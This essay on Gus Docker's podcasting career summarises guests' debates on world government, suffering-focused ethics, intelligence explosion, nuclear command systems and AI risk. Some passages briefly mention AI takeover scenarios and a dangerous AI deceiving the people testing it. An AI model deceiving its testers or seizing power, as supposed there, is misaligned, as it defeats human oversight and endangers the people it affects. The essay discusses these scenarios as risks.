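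Caplan's other objection was that a world government might become a tyranny that never ends. Tyrannies have usually had to compete with freer countries, and their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compete with or to compare their lives against. He thought unification would raise the risk of a crushing tyranny from very slight to at least medium, and that such a regime could last for thousands of years. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, he had estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

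Caplan made a strong case against conquest, but he didn't address Sinhababu's proposal to buy rulers out. He also said that nuclear war was far more worrying than AI or engineered pandemics. This gives some support to Sinhababu, since separate, armed countries create the danger of nuclear war for each other.

### Vinding on suffering and sudden AI takeover

Magnus Vinding has different priorities because he holds a suffering-focused view, which puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Docker's hedonism would favour a plan that created a billion blissful lives and a million lives of torment if the bliss outweighed the torment. On the stronger suffering-focused views, no amount of bliss for some can make up for the torment of others, so a vast future could be worse than a small one. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists artificial sentient beings among those Vinding hopes to protect.

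Vinding told Docker that AI progress would probably be gradual and spread over many places. The opposing view is that there could be an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can build a better one, which builds a better one still. Suppose AI's abilities double in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight years. But if improvements get harder to find fast enough, each doubling takes at least as long as the last and there is no explosion.

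Supporters often point out that chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, have no say in what humans do to the planet. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that early humans had much the same brains as people today but no science or advanced technology. Those came from language and from thousands of years of building on other people's inventions. Vinding thinks that going from no science to some science can happen only once, and that a single clever machine wouldn't repeat it alone.

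Vinding also argues that the range of human ability is wider than people assume. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, a novice is rated about 800 and the highest human rating ever is 2882. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. He cites estimates that perfect play would be rated around 3600, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a novice.

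But the example also supports the other side. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2 percent, so an AI doesn't have to be incomprehensible to beat us at everything that matters. Vinding's argument from culture is stronger against an isolated machine than against a language model, which learns from a large part of what humanity has written and can be copied thousands of times.

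Vinding (2021) gives economic evidence in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. Most economists don't expect such an explosion, innovation has slowed, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is ending. Many technologies are also too close to their physical limits to become ten or a hundred times more efficient. Vinding adds in *The future of growth* that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years.

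That limit rules out endless growth but still allows a long period of very fast growth. At 30 percent a year, far faster than any sustained growth in history, humanity would reach the limit in about 117 years. "Gradual" can also mean different things. Vinding (2017), in *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, includes *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will double in four years before it first doubles in one. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

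Vinding cares about this dispute because it affects where people who want to reduce suffering should put their effort. If one AI might suddenly take over, its design is nearly all that matters, but institutions and public values matter more if many groups develop AI gradually. His next book, *Reasoned Politics*, was about those institutions and values. He added in the chimpanzee essay that none of this was a reason to be complacent about AI.

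### Caplan's fanciful scenarios and Sinhababu's military AI

Caplan thought that worrying about AI risk while nuclear missiles stood ready was "a strange allocation of mental resources". When Docker asked whether the problem was a lack of comparable cases, Caplan said that all the fanciful scenarios that have ever excited the human imagination were comparable. Some of these, such as flight and travel to the Moon, came true, but immortality, invisibility and shooting fire from one's hands did not.

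He put engineered pandemics in the same category, though he found them less fanciful. A country that released a deadly virus would endanger its own people and invite a nuclear response, so he saw no strategic point in it. This is a reasonable argument about governments that want to survive, but it doesn't cover laboratory accidents or the case that worried Sinhababu, a group that wants everyone dead.

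Caplan said he would change his mind "a lot" if a prediction market put the chance of very serious AI risk at 10 percent, and even more if taxes and fees didn't keep people from correcting bad odds. Nobody could collect winnings after extinction, so when Caplan made a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the idea of an intelligence explosion, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030.

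Caplan was just as doubtful about mass unemployment. He said machines have destroyed particular jobs for centuries, and people have found others. When Docker asked what would happen if machines could do everything better, Caplan answered that a person a tenth as productive as a robot could still earn a tenth of what the robot earns. That may not be much, because robots that are cheap to copy would earn very little. Caplan recognised this possibility when he compared humans to horses, whose labour lost nearly all its value. Even then, he would give money to those who need it rather than provide a universal basic income, which would also go to the owners of land and shares.

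Sinhababu took AI risk more seriously and was most afraid of military AI. He thought governments would probably develop it in secret, so fewer people could check whether it was safe, and it would be closer to weapons from the start. He also worried that an AI might hack into existing nuclear arsenals. Neither danger depends on an intelligence explosion, so Vinding's arguments don't apply to either.

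### How the AI views have aged

AI has advanced a great deal since these conversations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is one of the main supporters of the view Vinding opposes. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, an essay for animal advocates, cites the group's argument that AI progress has no strict speed limit and no reason to stop short of superintelligence.

Vinding has kept to his position. He updated the reading list in November 2023, and it now includes his essay *Reasons that reduce the probability of extinction from rogue AGI*.

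Caplan soon had to revise his opinion of what AI could do. In early 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Within about three months, a newer model got an A on the same midterm, as he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023).

Three months before his episode, Carlsmith made public *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh, *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, he discussed how to prevent an AI takeover and how to avoid becoming tyrants while trying to control the future.

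## How did Docker come to host the Future of Life Institute Podcast?

Docker took over a podcast that had lost its host. On 8 February 2022, six days after the Sinhababu episode came out, FLI advertised for a "Podcast Host and Director". Jones (2022), in *Special Newsletter*, wrote that the new host would also supervise production, editing, publishing and promotion. FLI wanted someone with a plan to improve the show and expand its audience. At the time, it released about two episodes a month, in audio and video, and each reached between 6,000 and 9,000 people.

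Ten days later, FLI said farewell to Lucas Perry, the show's departing host. The job was full-time and remote (Jones, 2022, *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*). The first deadline was 25 February, but FLI would keep taking applications until it filled the post.

The last episode from Perry's time came out on 4 March, with Daniela and Dario Amodei discussing Anthropic, the AI company they had recently co-founded. Docker released the Burja conversation a week later. FLI's podcast then released no episodes for seven months, and Docker released no more episodes of his own show.

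The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) was still advertising the post on 1 June, nearly 12 weeks after the Burja episode, so Docker may not have given up his show for the new job. Either FLI hired him later than that, or it left the advertisement up while it settled the details. The Sinhababu episode, half of which was about world government and extinction, came out before FLI's February notice, so the political turn in Docker's last episodes may not have been an audition for FLI, which works on nuclear war among other risks.

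The Future of Life Institute (FLI) didn't explain why it chose Docker when it relaunched the podcast. In its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), FLI celebrated the "re-launch" without naming him, and its profile of him leaves out the Utilitarian Podcast. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, interviewed Docker for its *Existential Hope Podcast* (2024), but its summary covers his views of the future and not how he got the job. It is clear that Docker succeeded Perry and that the Utilitarian Podcast had a lot in common with FLI's, but not why FLI picked him.

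Docker was at least an obvious candidate. He had run an interview show largely by himself, adding transcripts and timestamps as it went on. FLI's podcast also already covered topics that would have suited the Utilitarian Podcast. For example, Perry's January 2022 conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers covered moral realism, Nozick's experience machine and whether consciousness is the foundation of value, according to the show notes in Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast*.

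### The first interview

Docker told listeners on 6 October 2022, "I'm the new host and my name is Gus Docker." His guest in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) was a former Pentagon and White House official who ran the Institute for Security and Technology. They discussed the systems that let a president order a nuclear strike and are meant to prevent anyone else from doing so. The United States uses more than 200 separate systems for this.

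Docker began with a definition, as he often had on his own show, and then asked why so much of the technology was old. Reiner said that digital systems give intruders more ways in, and that one US commander had suggested going back to analogue for some components. Docker next asked about the trade-off between speed and security. Countries want to react faster than their enemies, but a system built for speed leaves leaders less time to find out whether an attack is real.

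Docker summed up the resulting arms race as one in which "no country is interested in escalating, but all countries are incentivized to escalate". Sinhababu had wanted a world government to solve this kind of collective action problem. Reiner, who had a more modest remedy, argued that a country that trusts its command systems to work after an attack has less reason to strike first and can manage with fewer warheads. Improving a rival's nuclear command system could therefore make everyone safer, which Reiner acknowledged is counterintuitive.

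Docker suggested that more communication between nuclear states was almost purely good. Reiner mostly agreed, but said leaders had sometimes tried to use the hotline between Washington and Moscow to manipulate each other, and that China didn't always answer. The existing hotlines also connect only two countries at a time. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the United States, Britain, France and probably China would all need to talk to Russia. Reiner's organisation was designing CATALINK, a secure text-messaging system that all their leaders could use.

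The episode ended with about seven minutes on the war in Ukraine, the subject of Docker's last independent episode. The next two guests, the scientists Brian Toon and Alan Robock, study nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world. Nuclear winter was also a priority for the Future of Life Institute, which had given its annual award in August to the people who discovered and popularised it. That autumn the institute published an open letter against nuclear escalation and offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war. Docker's first three subjects may therefore reflect his employer's plans as much as his own interests.

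### Shorter episodes, every week

FLI had released eight episodes in the six months before the break. After the relaunch, it released one every Thursday for at least 30 weeks. Episodes with Docker's first seven guests ran through the end of 2022.

| First episode | Guest | Subjects | Parts | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Philip Reiner | Nuclear command systems | 1 | 47 min |
| 13 October | Brian Toon | Nuclear winter, asteroids, volcanoes | 1 | 49 min |
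| 20 October | Alan Robock | Nuclear winter, famine, geoengineering | 1 | 41 min |
| 27 October | Ajeya Cotra | AI forecasts, AI catastrophe, rapid change | 3 | 2 h 25 min |
| 17 November | Robin Hanson | Aliens, AI forecasts | 2 | 1 h 50 min |
| 1 December | Vincent Boulanin | AI in nuclear weapons and other military uses | 2 | 1 h 32 min |
| 15 December | Anders Sandberg | ChatGPT, the limits of physics, the value of the future | 3 | 2 h 49 min |

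These 13 episodes average about 50 minutes, roughly a third of the average on Docker's old show, but the longest conversations were hardly shorter. Cotra's three parts, of 47, 54 and 44 minutes, total 145 minutes, almost exactly the length of an average Utilitarian episode. Docker now gave each subject its own episode, so listeners could hear Cotra's forecasts without the rest of the conversation. His release pace changed much more than the length of his longest conversations. His fourteenth interview for FLI came out 105 days after the first, while the 14 episodes of the Utilitarian Podcast had taken 559 days.

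None of the 13 episodes was mainly about metaethics. Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, first discussed when AI might transform the economy. One of her methods, biological anchors, uses the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of similar ability, and then when someone could afford that much. The method draws on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which he had discussed with Docker in 2021. In the second part, Cotra described how a company using only naive safety measures could train a dangerous AI, and discussed whether the AI could deceive the people testing it.

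AI became the main subject after New Year. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, appeared in three consecutive episodes. So did Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Lennart Heim discussed how governments could regulate AI by controlling access to the chips it needs. Even an April episode on venture capital with the investor Maryanna Saenko included about six minutes on AI.

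### Old questions in new episodes

Sandberg was the first Utilitarian guest to return. He and Docker again discussed the grand futures from their 2020 episode, and added about four minutes on trade between people with different moral theories. In such a trade, each side gives way on what matters less to it. Someone who cares mostly about the number of happy lives might accept a nature reserve on Earth in return for the freedom to do as they like in distant galaxies.

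Their last episode, on the value of the future, was the most like the old show. Docker and Sandberg asked whether the universe could contain infinite value. That possibility is a problem for utilitarians because adding a happy life to an infinite total leaves it unchanged, so saving someone would seem not to make the world better. They also discussed how to balance strange philosophical conclusions against common sense, a question on which Docker had disagreed with Caplan and Huemer.

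Docker also returned to the subject of aliens. Hanson, an economist, explained his theory of "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and take every suitable planet, leaving no room for others to develop later. This would explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. Docker had discussed alien life and its ethics with Ćirković, and he asked Hanson whether theories about aliens should change what people do now.

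In January 2023, Docker and Leahy spent more than 12 minutes discussing what makes humans more powerful than chimpanzees, the question behind Vinding's argument against a sudden AI takeover. They then talked about whether people could give AI humanity's culture directly.

Docker returned to suffering-focused ethics in March 2023, in two episodes with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding had co-founded. They talked about artificial sentience, the spread of suffering through space, and how to avoid increasing suffering by accident. Docker also asked whether the whole project was hopelessly difficult, which is close to the objection Rosenqvist had considered, that utilitarianism can't guide anyone.

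### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

Docker is still FLI's podcast host and director. By 12 June 2026 the show had 269 episodes and about 310 hours of audio. Play Podcasts credits the whole catalogue to him, but the show goes back to 2015, and its busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes. Other people have done some of the interviews since 2022. FLI's Emilia Javorsky interviewed Sean Ekins about the dangers of AI drug discovery in January 2023, and a February 2026 episode with Ryan Kidd came from Nathan Labenz's podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*.

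The Future of Life Institute promises conversations "each week" on the show's home page, but it released only 15 episodes in the first five and a half months of 2026. Docker no longer splits every long conversation into separate episodes. In November 2025 he released a conversation of more than two hours with William MacAskill, Bykvist's co-author on *Moral Uncertainty*, as one episode.

That episode shows how Docker's old subjects fit into the new show. MacAskill spent about nine minutes on utopias and population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. The repugnant conclusion, which Tännsjö accepts, is a problem in population ethics. Most of the conversation was about the choices people will have to make because of advanced AI. MacAskill discussed making deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and the danger of locking in moral mistakes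 before anyone has noticed them. AI safety, which had been a possible application of moral uncertainty on the Utilitarian Podcast, was now the main subject, and moral uncertainty came up as part of it.

In December 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud described how people could lose power without a sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies now have to consider ordinary people partly because they need their labour and taxes. If AI does the work, that pressure weakens, and even property rights may not protect people for long. This complicates Vinding's preference for gradual change, since society could lose control gradually too. It also challenges Caplan, who assumed that owners would keep their wealth and proposed giving money to those in need. Duvenaud questioned whether people without economic power could keep such payments going.

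Andrea Miotti, the founder of the nonprofit Control AI, appeared on the podcast in February 2026 to argue for a global ban on AI systems that could outsmart and overpower humans. He compared the AI industry's lobbying to that of tobacco companies. Inviting Miotti doesn't show that Docker supports a ban, since he had also invited Caplan, who dismissed AI risk, and the podcast he now hosts belongs to an organisation that campaigns on AI.

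The autumn of 2026 was busier, with at least ten episodes between 23 September and 2 December. Their subjects included a possible AI agreement between the United States and China, the use of AI to choose military targets, and people's emotional attachment to machines. The journalist Garrison Lovely appeared in *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), discussed swarms of rogue AI bots in November, and Leahy returned 12 days later to discuss swarms of AI agents. FLI doesn't name the interviewer on its pages for these episodes, so the episodes are better evidence of the show's direction than of Docker's own work.

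The newest episode, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, came out on 2 December and features Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. A month earlier, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) had argued in *The Rights Monster* that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious AI of today's kind wouldn't have the right sort of consciousness for personhood. On the hedonistic utilitarian view that Docker defended on his own show, an AI's suffering would matter as much as anyone's, whether or not it was a person. A hedonistic utilitarian could still agree with Aguirre about the law if granting rights to AI would cause humans to lose control and lead to more suffering overall.

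### Docker's hopes for the future

In the 47-minute Foresight interview, released on 26 January 2024, Docker acknowledged existential risks from AI but was excited about the future. He compared the gap between today's technology and far-future technology to the gap between the Stone Age and the present, so the details are nearly impossible to imagine. He looked forward to technologies for exploring consciousness and having new kinds of experience.

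Docker was more specific about mental health. According to the Foresight Institute, he expected that people would one day be able to manage and improve their wellbeing easily, and that happiness and productivity would support each other. This is a natural hope for someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, and it fits the interest in valence that had led him to Berridge and Gómez Emilsson. He may have sounded more optimistic than he was because Foresight set up the programme to collect positive scenarios.
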